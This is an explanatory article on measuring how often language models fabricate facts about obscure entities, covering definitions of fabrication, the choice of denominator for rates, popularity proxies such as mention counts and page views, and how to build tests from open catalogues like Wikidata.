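# Measuring how often language models fabricate facts about rare entities, using open structured databases

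## What counts as a fabrication, and how is its rate computed?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this in pretraining, when the program processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit that text well. A model can correctly name the capital of France because the training text repeated that fact often enough to affect the weights, even though the weights contain no list of facts that an engineer could read. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for what a model can output from its weights alone.

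Fabrication becomes a problem with facts that few texts mention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts such facts with spelling, which follows regular patterns, so spelling errors disappear as models grow. The founding year of a small museum follows no such pattern. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, notes that someone who can narrow a founding year to between 1500 and 2025 still faces about 500 candidates, and general knowledge is little help in choosing among them. A model that lacks the fact can say so or produce a plausible year anyway. In May 2024, Li asked GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, about Hackergame, a computer-security contest at Li's university. The model recognised the contest but invented names for its challenges.

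This section covers answers given without search. A model with a search engine can look up the year, so its errors depend partly on what the search returns. Google DeepMind (2025) publishes separate scores for parametric knowledge and for search. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 specialist questions, gives models no tools or supporting documents.

### Catalogues, records and triples

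Measuring how models handle obscure facts takes thousands of such facts, each with a known answer. Open structured databases of entities and their properties, called catalogues here, contain many of them. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, describes people, places, works and organisations of every kind. OpenAlex covers scholarly publications and their authors, and DBLP does the same for computer science. A catalogue's entry for one entity is called a record. Records consist largely of triples, which are statements made of a subject, a property and a value.

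The record for the Tarnholt Museum, a small maritime museum invented for this example, might contain the triples (Tarnholt Museum, founded in, 1921), (Tarnholt Museum, founder, Tarnholt town council) and (Tarnholt Museum, director, Marta Lind). A triple can be turned into a test question by hiding its value and asking for it. The first triple becomes "In what year was the Tarnholt Museum founded?", and the hidden value, 1921, becomes the gold answer, which is the answer the test counts as correct.

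Catalogues hold millions of machine-readable records, so a short program can pick entities, fill in a question template and store the gold answers without an expert writing anything. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws a fresh random set of entities for each run, which would be impractical by hand.

Databases also contain facts that a model could not supply when writing questions. Li first asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to write questions at set levels of difficulty. About 82% of its candidate questions fell in the two easiest of seven tiers, regardless of the difficulty requested. Li then used outside sources for the harder tiers. Of the 1,400 questions in the final set, 557 came from Wikidata and 345 from records of computer scientists in DBLP and OpenAlex.

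### What a judge can and cannot call a fabrication

Most of the literature uses the term "hallucination", which has several meanings. OpenAI uses it for plausible but false statements. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input. By that definition, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names the Tokyo games as the latest Summer Olympics, even if the user asks once the 2024 Paris games are over. The meaning of "fabrication" varies too. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers with labelled errors, uses it for invented content such as a non-existent entity, and gives wrong dates and wrong numbers their own labels.

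A fabrication here is a specific false claim that a model states as fact, whatever the internal cause. This definition is behavioural, so outsiders can apply it by comparing the model's response with evidence about the world. A definition that refers to the training data requires knowing what was in it, and developers of leading models seldom publish that. (Bang and colleagues get round the problem by taking their questions from Wikipedia and assuming that the training data of most advanced models includes it.) The behavioural definition does not distinguish a year that the model made up from one that it reproduced faithfully from a mistaken web page. Anyone who wants to explain errors will need to separate the two, but the difference does not matter for counting how often users receive falsehoods.

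If a tester asks for the founding year of the Tarnholt Museum and the model answers "1934", which doesn't match the gold answer, that response is a fabrication. Some other responses also fail to match the gold answer, or match it only in part, but need different labels.

An outdated answer is false now but was once true. If a tester asks who directs the museum and the model names the person who left the post last spring instead of the current director, Marta Lind, dated evidence shows where the answer came from. Naming someone who never held the post would be a fabrication.

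Answers are harder to classify when entities share a name. For example, "1958" may be the founding year of another Tarnholt Museum, an art gallery in another country. If the question contained only the name, the model answered a legitimate reading of it, and the test is at fault. But if the question specified the maritime museum and its country, the answer is a fabrication, because the model attached a false date to a clearly identified entity. Li therefore includes a distinguishing detail, such as a country or region, in each question from Wikidata, and Robertson and colleagues add context such as a person's years of birth and death.

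An answer can be true but less precise than the question required, such as "the early 1920s". Jackson and colleagues label such answers separately as partly correct, for example when a model replies 25 and the reference value is 24.8. If a model says that a museum owns 300 ship models and the record contains nothing about the collection, the claim is unverifiable, meaning that the chosen evidence neither supports nor contradicts it, though the claim may well be true.

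Finally, the model may abstain, meaning that it says it does not know or declines to answer. In *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on concepts that do not exist, researchers read 64 abstentions by hand and found that 35.9% still made specific factual claims about related concepts. For example, a model might say it does not know when the Tarnholt Museum was founded, then add that the shipowner Ivar Holm founded it. This response counts as an abstention on the founding year, but it also contains a separate, false claim about Holm.

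*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) includes an audit of 606 flagged cases, of which only 284 were true hallucinations. Another 235 were mistakes by the verifier, 50 reflected differences between sources, and 37 were version mismatches. Ignoring these distinctions and counting every flag as a hallucination would have more than doubled the count.

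### Three denominators

A judge, either a person or another model, compares each response with the gold answer and labels it. The simplest scheme has three labels; *FactNet* (2026), for instance, sorts answers to 2,000 questions about catalogue facts into correct, hallucinated and refused. Let C be the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong ones and A the number of abstentions. W should contain only fabrications, but it often also includes outdated answers and answers that confuse the entity with a namesake, because a judge who sees only the gold answer cannot tell these apart.

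A fabrication rate is the share of fabrications in some stated set of responses, and three different sets are in common use. Dividing W by all questions gives a rate per question. Dividing it by the questions that the model actually answered gives a rate per answer. The remaining option is to divide by the misses, that is, by every question on which the model failed to give the correct answer, whether it answered wrongly or abstained. Two invented models, P and Q, each answer the same 100 questions:

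| | Formula | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | C / W / A | 75 / 20 / 5 | 10 / 30 / 60 |
| Fabrications per question | W/(C+W+A) | 20/100 = 20% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Fabrications per answer | W/(C+W) | 20/95 = 21% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Fabrications per miss | W/(W+A) | 20/25 = 80% | 30/90 = 33% |

P has a lower fabrication rate than Q per question and per answer, but a much higher rate per miss. The per-question and per-answer rates can also rank the models differently. If Q had abstained on half of the questions it got wrong, its per-question rate would have dropped to 15%, below P's, but 60% of its answers would still have been false.

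Published papers use the term "hallucination rate" for all of these rates. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, uses it for the per-question rate. Bang and colleagues use it for the per-answer rate, which they clarify with the words "when not refused". Jackson and colleagues use it for the per-miss rate and include partly correct answers in the denominator. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in medical assistants, also uses a per-miss formula.

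The per-question rate measures how often a person who asks these questions gets a false answer. The per-answer rate helps in deciding how far to trust an answer the model has given, but it doesn't show how often the model answers. For example, Bang and colleagues found almost the same per-answer rate on short questions for two models from Meta, 48% for the small Llama-3.1-8B and 50% for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. But the small model refused 83% of the questions and the larger one 20%. Multiplying each per-answer rate by the share of questions answered gives about 8 false answers per 100 questions for the small model and 40 for the larger.

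The per-miss rate measures how often a model asserts a wrong answer when it does not produce the right one. Readers regularly mistake it for how often a user meets a falsehood. A DeepLearning.AI news item, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, explained the figure from Jackson and colleagues' test as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those two numbers cannot both be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. With 54 correct answers per 100 questions, there are 46 misses, and 88% of 46 is about 40. The model therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly 40% of the questions, which is still high. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* correctly warned that a sister model's rate of 91% did not mean that 91% of its answers were false.

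A model can also get a low per-miss rate while knowing very little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on a 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the testing company behind Jackson and colleagues' benchmark. The rates are also not quite comparable between models, because each covers only the questions that model missed. In the table, P's 80% covers 25 questions, while Q's 33% covers 90, many of which P answered correctly.

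The choice of denominator can determine whether a study finds that a model fabricates more often about rare entities. For example, a model asked about 100 famous museums might give 90 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions. Asked about 100 obscure museums, it might give 10 correct answers, 72 wrong ones and 18 abstentions. If a miss is either a wrong answer or an abstention, the model fabricates on 80% of its misses in both groups, but its fabrication rate per question rises from 8% to 72%. A researcher who published only the per-miss rate would report that rarity makes no difference, even though users would get nine times as many fabrications when asking about the obscure museums.

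### One answer or many claims

So far each response has had a single label, which suits short questions. Tests built from databases tend to use short questions because a triple provides exactly one gold answer. But people also ask models for longer texts, which can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next. Evaluators usually split these texts into single claims and check each one.

Suppose a model writes that the Tarnholt Museum is a maritime museum, dates from 1921, occupies a former customs house, was founded by Ivar Holm, and owns 300 ship models. The database record supports the type of museum and the year, contradicts the founder, and contains nothing about the building or the collection. Only the contradicted claim counts as a fabrication, so the rate is one in five, or 20%. Excluding the two unverifiable claims raises it to one in three. If the rate is instead the share of texts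 that contain a fabrication, it is 100%, because this is the only text.

Claim-level and response-level error rates also differ in real conversations. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. The models had web access, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic here, and neither can be converted into a short-answer rate. Padding also lowers a claim-level rate, because a model that surrounds one false date with ten safe generalities scores better than one that states only the false date.

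The scoring rule must also cover omitted facts. Robertson and colleagues ask for an overview of about 200 words that must include three named facts, and they mark a fact as incorrect if the text states it wrongly or leaves it out. This measures knowledge reasonably well but overstates fabrication, since a text that never mentions the founding year makes no false claim about it. In long texts, models may avoid a question more often by leaving the fact out and writing about something else than by declining to answer. In the experiments for *HalluHard* (2026), models abstained substantially more often on short questions than on long open-ended ones.

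## How can the rarity of an entity be measured?

The ideal measure of rarity would be the number of training documents that state the fact a question asks for. For the founding year of the Tarnholt Museum, these would be the documents that give 1921 as the year and clearly identify the museum. Li calls this number "effective mention frequency." Outsiders cannot count these documents for most commercial models because the training text is secret. Researchers therefore rely on popularity proxies, such as page views or citations, which are observable stand-ins for how often people write about an entity.

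Most proxies measure how rare an entity is, not how rare a particular fact about it is. Thousands of documents may name a famous bridge while only a few give the year it opened. Li compared questions about names with questions about founding years, grouping the entities by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. For entities with 6 to 15 editions, models recognised 61% of the names and 53% of the years on average. For entities with 16 or more, the average rose to 73% for names but fell to 47% for years, although this group contained only 39 questions. The kind of entity also matters. Models did better on the founding years of journals than the number of language editions would predict, and worse on the founding years of towns. Li attributes this to bibliographies constantly repeating the details of journals, while a town's founding date often appears only in the history section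 of its Wikipedia article. This explanation is plausible, but Li did not test it by counting documents.

### Counting documents that state the fact

Some developers publish their training text, so researchers can estimate rarity fairly directly by counting the documents that name both the subject and the answer. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the question of where the poet Dante was born. A document that mentions both Dante and Florence may well give his birthplace, but it could also be about his exile from the city.

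Counting such documents requires entity linking, in which a program finds names and matches each one to an entry in a catalogue. Kandpal and colleagues ran a linker called DBpedia Spotlight over 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it. The count for the question is the number of documents that appear on both Dante's list and Florence's list.

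To check the method, they took 300 trivia questions from TriviaQA and read one matching document for each. Only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Errors of this size matter little when comparing facts with ten matching documents to facts with ten thousand, but they matter more for very low counts, because a count of two may include no document that states the fact. The researchers also discarded every question with a count of zero because they thought the linker had probably made a mistake. If some of those zeros were correct, as they may have been, the study excluded the rarest facts.

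A simpler measure is the number of documents that mention the subject, whether or not they also mention the answer. Kandpal and colleagues tested this count and the equivalent count for the answer. Both correlated with accuracy across the full set of questions, but neither did for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Counting mentions of a single entity is therefore least informative for the rare facts that a long-tail study examines.

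In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) made the counts more accurate by labelling a training corpus before training any models on it. They marked some 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities in English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained 12 small models on the text. Hyperlinks are the most reliable source of labels, but Wikipedia's style guide recommends linking only the first mention of an entity in an article. An entity linker finds further mentions by name, and a coreference program, which groups expressions that refer to the same thing, adds phrases such as "the team". In an article on the American football player Josh Allen, the labels show that "Buffalo" means his team in one sentence and the city in another.

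Gottesman and colleagues used these labels to compare several measures of rarity on the same model. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer tracked accuracy more closely than the number that mention either one, and more closely than page views. This agrees with the result from TriviaQA. However, the largest LMEnt model has only a billion weights, and all the LMEnt models were trained only on Wikipedia. Most web text has no hyperlinks to encyclopedia entries, so labelling the training text of a large model would depend more on the linker.

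If a model's training data is secret, a researcher can count documents in an open collection and hope that the secret one is similar. Kandpal and colleagues found some support for this when they ranked the TriviaQA questions by document count in each of their five collections. Spearman's correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. But TriviaQA mostly asks about facts with between 100 and 100,000 matching documents. A rarer fact that appears on only three web pages could easily be present in one collection and absent from another.

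### Counting names

A method that needs less computation is to search the training text for the entity's name. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for entities from Wikidata5M, a subset of Wikidata. It searches Dolma, the open 11-terabyte text collection used to train the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. An ordinary text search for 100 entities took 20 hours, while the same search took 20 minutes with a compressed index of the whole collection.

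Many entities have several names, and He and colleagues added up the counts for all of them. Including aliases catches mentions that would otherwise be missed, but it also brings in mentions of other things. For example, Wikidata's aliases for the United States include "us", as Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) point out in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 remove aliases that commonly refer to something else before they counted names in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train newer OLMo models.

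Gottesman and colleagues measured how much aliases reduce the accuracy of name searches. They retrieved passages by name and had another model judge whether each passage mentioned the intended entity. When they searched for the main name with its exact capitals, the share of correct passages fell to 84% as they retrieved more passages per entity. It fell to 27% when they added aliases and ignored capitals, but stayed above 97% with their own labels. If a small museum shares its name with a city, a name count would credit it with the city's mentions and make it look famous. Name counts therefore tend to remove obscure entities with common names from the rare group.

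Even with a perfect count, researchers must choose whether to count mentions of the entity or of the particular name in the question. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether the name matters by using Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader from "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. They kept each question and its gold answer fixed and changed only the subject's name. When asked for David Guetta's occupation, the model Pythia-12B correctly answered that he is a DJ, but when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back, it answered "actor". Across 13 models, small spelling changes seldom turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, while alternative names and abbreviations did so more often.

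The researchers then counted all linked mentions of each entity (entity frequency) and those that used the exact name in the question (name frequency). Because the two counts tend to rise together, the researchers calculated partial correlations, which show how strongly each count is related to accuracy after accounting for the other. For questions that used the title of the Wikipedia article, entity frequency had a partial correlation of 0.10 to 0.20 in all ten models with open training text, while the partial correlation for name frequency was close to zero or slightly negative. For questions that used other names, both counts had small positive correlations. Testers can therefore use entity frequency alone when their questions use standard names, but should also measure name frequency when they use nicknames or abbreviations.

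These correlations are weak, and they leave out the rarest names because Nishida and colleagues dropped every case in which the linker found no mention of the entity or of the name. In the analysis for the Pythia models, 4,284 of 30,560 combinations of fact and name (14%) remained.

### Page views and language editions

Page views can be used to measure rarity without access to a model's training text. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, publishes daily view counts for each article, and a researcher can add them up over a chosen period. The period should end when the training text does, because a subject's popularity can rise sharply afterward. Mozafari and colleagues stopped at December 2024 for this reason, and they give Greenland as an example.

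Total views also don't show how attention was spread over time. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which names models recognise, divides an event's total views over a year by its views on the busiest day to get an effective duration in days. For an article with 365,000 views, the effective duration is 365 days if interest was steady and peaked at 1,000 views a day, but five days if it came in a burst that peaked at 73,000. According to the same study, views of English articles make an event look minor even if it was enormous in a country where few people read English. Views can also split between related articles, such as one on a killing and another on the protests that followed.

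Page views are much better at separating obscure entities from famous ones than at ranking the obscure ones. Mozafari and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of about 0.755 between an entity's page views and its mentions in the training text, averaged over people, places, organisations, works of art and products. But they had sampled 5,000 entities of each type and kept only the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. Removing the middle makes a correlation look stronger, because almost any reasonable measure can tell the two extremes apart. Among the least-mentioned entities alone, the correlation was only about 0.10, and for people it was practically zero. The 0.10 may be too low, since these entities differ little in their number of mentions and a few miscounted names could reorder them.

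*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a weaker overall relationship, with a Spearman correlation of 0.351 between page views in 2024 and the number of times a name occurred in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles. The text sample was far smaller than a full training corpus, and small samples make counts for rare names unreliable.

Some researchers instead count the language editions of Wikipedia that have an article on the entity. This number is easy to obtain because each Wikidata record lists the articles, but it measures how widely the world's editors have covered the entity, not how much text exists about it. In Li's questions from Wikidata, the number of editions had a Pearson correlation of 0.502 with recognition, which is roughly the share of models that answered correctly. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two quantities follow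 a straight line. For the 78 questions with English page-view data, the correlation between views and recognition was 0.774. The two correlations come from different sets of questions, so comparing them directly is not fair. But when Li used both measures together to predict recognition, the number of editions added almost nothing to what page views predicted. Li's explanation is that English page views approximate the amount of English discussion, which is what the training text contains.

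### Catalogue statements and citations

Another proxy is the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata. This is convenient for researchers who already draw their questions from Wikidata, but it is a poor guide to how often the entity appears in training text. He and colleagues counted how often each entity in Wikidata5M appeared as the subject or value of a Wikidata triple, and compared this with how often its names appeared in Dolma. On a logarithmic scale, the two counts had a Pearson correlation of 0.291, which means that the number of triples accounts for only about 8% of the variation in mentions. The Spearman correlation was 0.255. Errors in the Dolma counts probably lowered both correlations somewhat, because the researchers included aliases without checking for namesakes.

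The two may also differ because a volunteer who imports a national register of museums can add thirty statements about the Tarnholt Museum without anyone writing a sentence about it. Mismatches occur for well-known entities too. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, ESPN and Dell Technologies each had at least 15 links from other entities in the study's database of facts, but appeared only once in its sample of Wikipedia text. One mention of ESPN in about 100 million tokens is surprisingly few, so the name matching may have missed some.

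A researcher's rarity is usually estimated from the number of citations to their work. Li tested 345 computer scientists and found a Spearman correlation of 0.575 between their citations in OpenAlex and the rate at which models recognised them. Citations and the h-index, a related measure of a scholar's output, together explained only about 35% of the variation in that rate. This may be partly because a citation usually puts a name in a bibliography, whereas popular software leads to tutorials, blog posts and course notes. For example, every model recognised Tri Dao, who had only about 3,000 citations in OpenAlex but is known for the widely used program FlashAttention.

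OpenAlex can also credit one person with another's citations. Li examined 20 researchers, including a few in computer systems who had many citations but whom models seldom recognised. According to Li's text, three of the four people in this group had profiles that included the citations of namesakes in chemistry, atmospheric science or medicine. (The accompanying table lists only three people and marks two of them as errors.) One of the affected profiles had about 46,000 citations and a recognition rate of 6%. Without the check, it would have suggested that models know little about some very prominent scientists. The sample is too small to show how common such errors are in OpenAlex as a whole, but a study that picks out highly cited people whom models fail to recognise will tend to select profiles with these errors.

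### Where the long tail begins

All these proxies are continuous scales, but many studies report results for "long-tail" entities as a group and so need a cutoff. In *TailNLG*, a test of how well models turn catalogue statements into sentences, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of the long tail. They counted the Wikidata statements for 20,000 entities in each of several categories, such as artists, and applied an 80/20 rule. The top 20% of entities, which account for 80% of the statements, are the head, and the rest are the long tail. From the long tail, they selected entities with a Wikipedia article in only one of English, Italian and Spanish.

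This rule gives a clear cutoff only if the top fifth of entities holds four-fifths of the statements. Suppose ten museums have 200, 120, 20, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4 statements. The top two hold 320 of the 400, or 80%, and the other eight form the long tail. Suppose ten villages have 14, 12, 11, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8 and 7. The top two hold only 26% of the statements, and it takes eight villages to reach 80%. The long tail contains eight villages if the cutoff is based on the top fifth of entities, but only two if it is based on the share of statements. The cutoff also differs between categories, because Draetta and colleagues calculate it separately for each one. An entity with 20 statements could be in the long tail of the museums but would be in the head of the villages.

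Other studies set their thresholds by counting mentions. In a study by He and colleagues, the lowest frequency range is up to 1,000 mentions in Dolma and covers about two-thirds of the entities examined, while the high range is more than 100,000 mentions and covers about 5%. The sparse group of Mozafari and colleagues is much narrower, at 200 of 5,000 entities, or 4% of each type. Rarity is also relative to the group under study. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted 441 million mentions of China in the training text of OLMo 2 and 6.8 million of Luxembourg. Luxembourg is rare for a country, yet its count is 68 times the threshold for high frequency in the Dolma study.

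The choice of measure can change which entities count as rare. The table below applies three cutoffs to three invented entities: at most 1,000 mentions in the training text, at most five language editions, and fewer than 20 catalogue statements.

| | Mentions | Language editions | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnholt Museum, with data from a national register | 700 (rare) | 2 (rare) | 45 (not rare) |
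| A bridge collapse that was briefly in the news | 30,000 (not rare) | 3 (rare) | 9 (rare) |
| A village with many short, automatically written articles | 300 (rare) | 25 (not rare) | 12 (rare) |

Each measure classifies a different pair of the three entities as rare. A study that measured rarity by catalogue statements would classify the bridge collapse as rare but not the museum, although the collapse appears in the training text more than forty times as often as the museum.

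Some measures of rarity also include the models' own results, which makes them unsuitable for testing whether rarity causes errors. Robertson and colleagues combine page views, links, statements, references and other counts into a popularity score, then adjust it for the type of entity. The adjustment depends on how well models answered questions about each type, so types with less accurate answers receive lower scores. Li used a series of increasingly capable models to sort questions into seven tiers, placing each question according to the weakest model that could answer it. Errors therefore rise from tier to tier partly by design, and a test of the effect of rarity would have to regroup the questions by an outside measure such as page views or citations.

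## How is a test built from an open catalogue?

Once researchers have a measure of rarity, they can build a test by picking entities from a catalogue, turning some of their triples into questions and deciding which answers to accept. Li followed all of these steps to build Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a set of 1,400 questions released in April 2026 and later revised. Li wanted to estimate how many weights models of undisclosed size have, on the theory that storing more facts takes more weights. Li's judge labels wrong answers and refusals separately, so researchers can also use the data to calculate fabrication rates.

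### Choosing entities

The builder first chooses a type of entity. Wikidata records usually include the entity's type, so a short query can return every museum. Li queried universities, journals, museums, bridges, sports clubs and places, and kept only those with a founding year or an equivalent property. The invented Tarnholt Museum would qualify because its record contains the triple (Tarnholt Museum, founded in, 1921).

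Many builders also require a Wikipedia article, which removes much of the long tail. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models for testing long answers. Wikidata had 426,449 rivers, but only 40,914 had an article in English Wikipedia. The researchers suspect that bulk imports from other databases account for most of the rest. They needed articles to check the models' answers against, so they also removed stubs, articles that Wikipedia's editors have marked as too short. That left 17,783 rivers, about 4% of the original total. Even the rarest rivers in this test are therefore much better documented than a typical river in Wikidata.

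The next step is to sample within popularity bands, because a plain random sample may contain too few famous entities for a comparison. Li ranked entities by the monthly views of their Wikipedia articles and sampled from each quarter of the ranking. If the Tarnholt Museum's article has 30 views a month, it might fall in the lowest quarter of museums. (Views only determined which entities Li considered, since the final tiers depend on which models could answer each question.)

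Braslavski and colleagues instead drew the boundaries so that each of three bands accounted for a third of all page views in 2024. Page views were so concentrated that the top band contained only 81 rivers and 20 disasters. They had wanted 100 of each, so they took the rest from the least-viewed band.

Bands with few questions give imprecise rates. If a model fabricates answers to 40% of 200 short questions, the margin of sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way. With 20 questions it is about 21 points, which could hide a large difference between bands.

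### Choosing a property and writing the question

A good property has one value that does not change. The Tarnholt Museum's founding year should stay the same, so it is a better choice than the museum's director. But even a founding year can have several defensible values. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026), an outside review of Li's test, gives the example of Oxford University, which had teaching by 1096 but received a royal charter in 1248. When Wikidata listed conflicting dates, Li kept the one with the most references and dropped the question if that did not resolve the conflict.

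The program must also read the right field. For the George Eastman Museum, Li's program stored 1905, the building's date, instead of 1947, the founding year that Wikidata correctly listed. A model that answered 1947 would have been marked wrong.

Asking about only one property makes a test easy to build but narrow. At first, every Wikidata question in Li's two hardest tiers asked for a founding year. Li later replaced about half of them, and the Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers now cover 16 kinds of fact, including where rivers end and who directed films. This variety makes the tiers harder to compare. If one tier has more questions about rivers and another more about founding years, a difference in fabrication rates could come from the kind of fact instead of its rarity.

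The question about each museum follows the same template, "In what year was the ... founded?", so differences between popularity bands cannot come from the phrasing.

The question still needs a distinguishing detail because many names are shared. Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 non-unique names among the rivers with English articles, and English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers. Li takes the detail from a different field of the record so that it does not reveal the answer. For the Tarnholt Museum, the question might become "In what year was the Tarnholt Museum, a maritime museum in Denmark, founded?" Some published questions lack such a detail, including "In what year was Museu da Misericórdia founded?", which includes neither a city nor a country.

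Adding a detail to a question can make it much easier. When Li added details to candidates for the hardest tier, about 30% moved down to the fifth tier because models could now answer them. Some of the earlier failures were probably due to confusion about which entity the question meant rather than missing knowledge, although a detail such as the country can also help a model guess.

The question should allow the model to abstain, for example by ending with "If you don't know, say so." Li includes such a sentence in the questions about computer scientists but not in the published Wikidata questions, and the general instructions are only to answer directly and concisely. If permission to abstain makes models abstain more often, the fabrication rates for computer scientists and museums in Li's test are not strictly comparable.

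### Why models write easy questions

Test builders need catalogues because models tend to write easy questions when asked for obscure ones. Li gave GPT-5 examples for each difficulty tier and rotated through eight regions of the world and six subject areas, but 82% of its candidate questions still landed in the two easiest tiers. A model with fewer than 8 billion weights could answer the questions in those tiers.

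According to Li, a model cannot write a question with a correct answer if it does not know the fact. This explains why GPT-5 could not supply the hardest questions, but not why so many of its questions were easy. In Li's results, GPT-5 answered 92% of fourth-tier questions and 80% of fifth-tier questions, so it knew many obscure facts that it did not turn into questions. One possible reason is that recalling a fact about a named museum is easier than thinking of an obscure museum. A model asked for obscure museums may list the ones that many articles describe as hidden gems. A catalogue avoids both problems because a program can pick any record, whether or not a model would have thought of it.

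### Questions about computer scientists

Li's 345 questions about computer scientists ask for each person's main research field, which is much easier to guess than a founding year. Li chose researchers from DBLP and OpenAlex by citation count, aiming for 10 to 50 citations in the hardest tier and 5,000 to 50,000 in the third and fourth. Li inferred the gold answer from where each person published. For example, papers at the main operating systems conferences indicate that the person works on operating systems.

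The 345 researchers fall into only 14 fields, and the largest, computer security, accounts for 62 of them. A model that always answered "computer security" would be right about 18% of the time without recognising anyone, so Li also asks for one paper, system, institution or co-author associated with the person. Li's example is Dan Schatzberg, whose field OpenAlex lists as computer architecture. A model could guess that popular field without ever having encountered his name, but to receive full marks it must also name something like EbbRT, a system he worked on, or Boston University.

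The judge compares each response with a file on the researcher that lists affiliations, named systems, places of publication, five frequent co-authors and five highly cited papers. A response earns one point for the right field with matching evidence and half a point for the right field alone, so a model that always guessed "computer security" would earn about 9% of the available points.

This design tests recognition well but is less suited to counting fabrications. Li's rules allow the judge to mark a response wrong if it confidently gives details that are absent from the file, so a model that names a real but little-cited paper could receive the same label as one that invents a paper. Half-point answers are also a problem, because they are neither fabrications nor full evidence that the model knows the person.

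Li excluded people with very common names from the sample because a question could not identify them reliably, and excluded machine-learning researchers because their work is unusually prominent in training text. Still, 43% of the questions in the three hardest tiers are about computer scientists, so an overall rate for those tiers depends heavily on one profession.

### Matching answers

The builder then sends the questions to each model under the same settings. Li asks each question once at temperature zero, at which the model normally chooses the most probable next token. According to Li's software instructions, running and scoring all 1,400 questions costs between about $0.10 and $3 per model. Li did not repeat the runs, so the results do not measure how much answers vary between attempts.

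Suppose a model replies that the Tarnholt Museum opened in 1934, but the catalogue gives 1921. A program can extract the year from the reply, compare it with the catalogue's and mark the answer wrong. But if the reply is "founded in 1921, moved to its present building in 1934," the program has to identify which year answers the question. A rule that accepts any reply containing 1921 would handle this case, but it would also accept "either 1921 or 1934."

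Full dates need a more careful rule. Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for details about 1,532 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. For Kuno Fischer, the model gave a birth date of 22 April 1824, while Wikidata has 23 July 1824. Boudourides's program splits each date into year, month and day, and treats two dates as matching if they share at least 60% of these parts. Fischer's dates share only the year, so they do not match. The program then looks for the model's date in DBpedia, a second open database, and counts the date as a hallucination only if it is missing there too.

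If the question had asked only for the year, the same answer would have been correct. The table below compares three possible rules for Fischer's birth date. The third row shows the model's actual answer, and the answers in the other rows are invented.

| Answer (gold answer: 1824-07-23) | Parts shared | At least 60% of parts | All parts | Year only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1824-07-23 | 3 of 3 | Match | Match | Match |
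| 1824-07-22 | 2 of 3 | Match | No match | Match |
| 1824-04-22 | 1 of 3 | No match | No match | Match |
| 1825-07-23 | 2 of 3 | Match | No match | No match |

The last row shows a flaw in the 60% rule, which accepts a date with the wrong year if the month and day are right. It also ignores the order of the parts, so it treats 4 July and 7 April of the same year as identical. A safer rule would compare the year, month and day separately, and the question would specify how precise the answer should be.

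The choice of rule substantially changes how many answers count as matches. Boudourides's published scores imply that about 280 of the model's 1,085 birth dates matched Wikidata under the 60% rule, but only about 196 of those same 1,085 answers matched when all parts had to agree.

Boudourides's program also accepts an answer if one piece of text contains the other. This sensibly matches "Kant" to "Immanuel Kant," but it would also match "Niger" to "Nigeria." The program can also miss a correct answer. If the gold answer for the Tarnholt Museum's founder is "Tarnholt town council" and a model answers "Tarnholt municipality," the two share only one of the gold answer's three words and do not match, even if both names refer to the same body. Builders can reduce such errors by adding the aliases in the founder's own record to the list of accepted answers.

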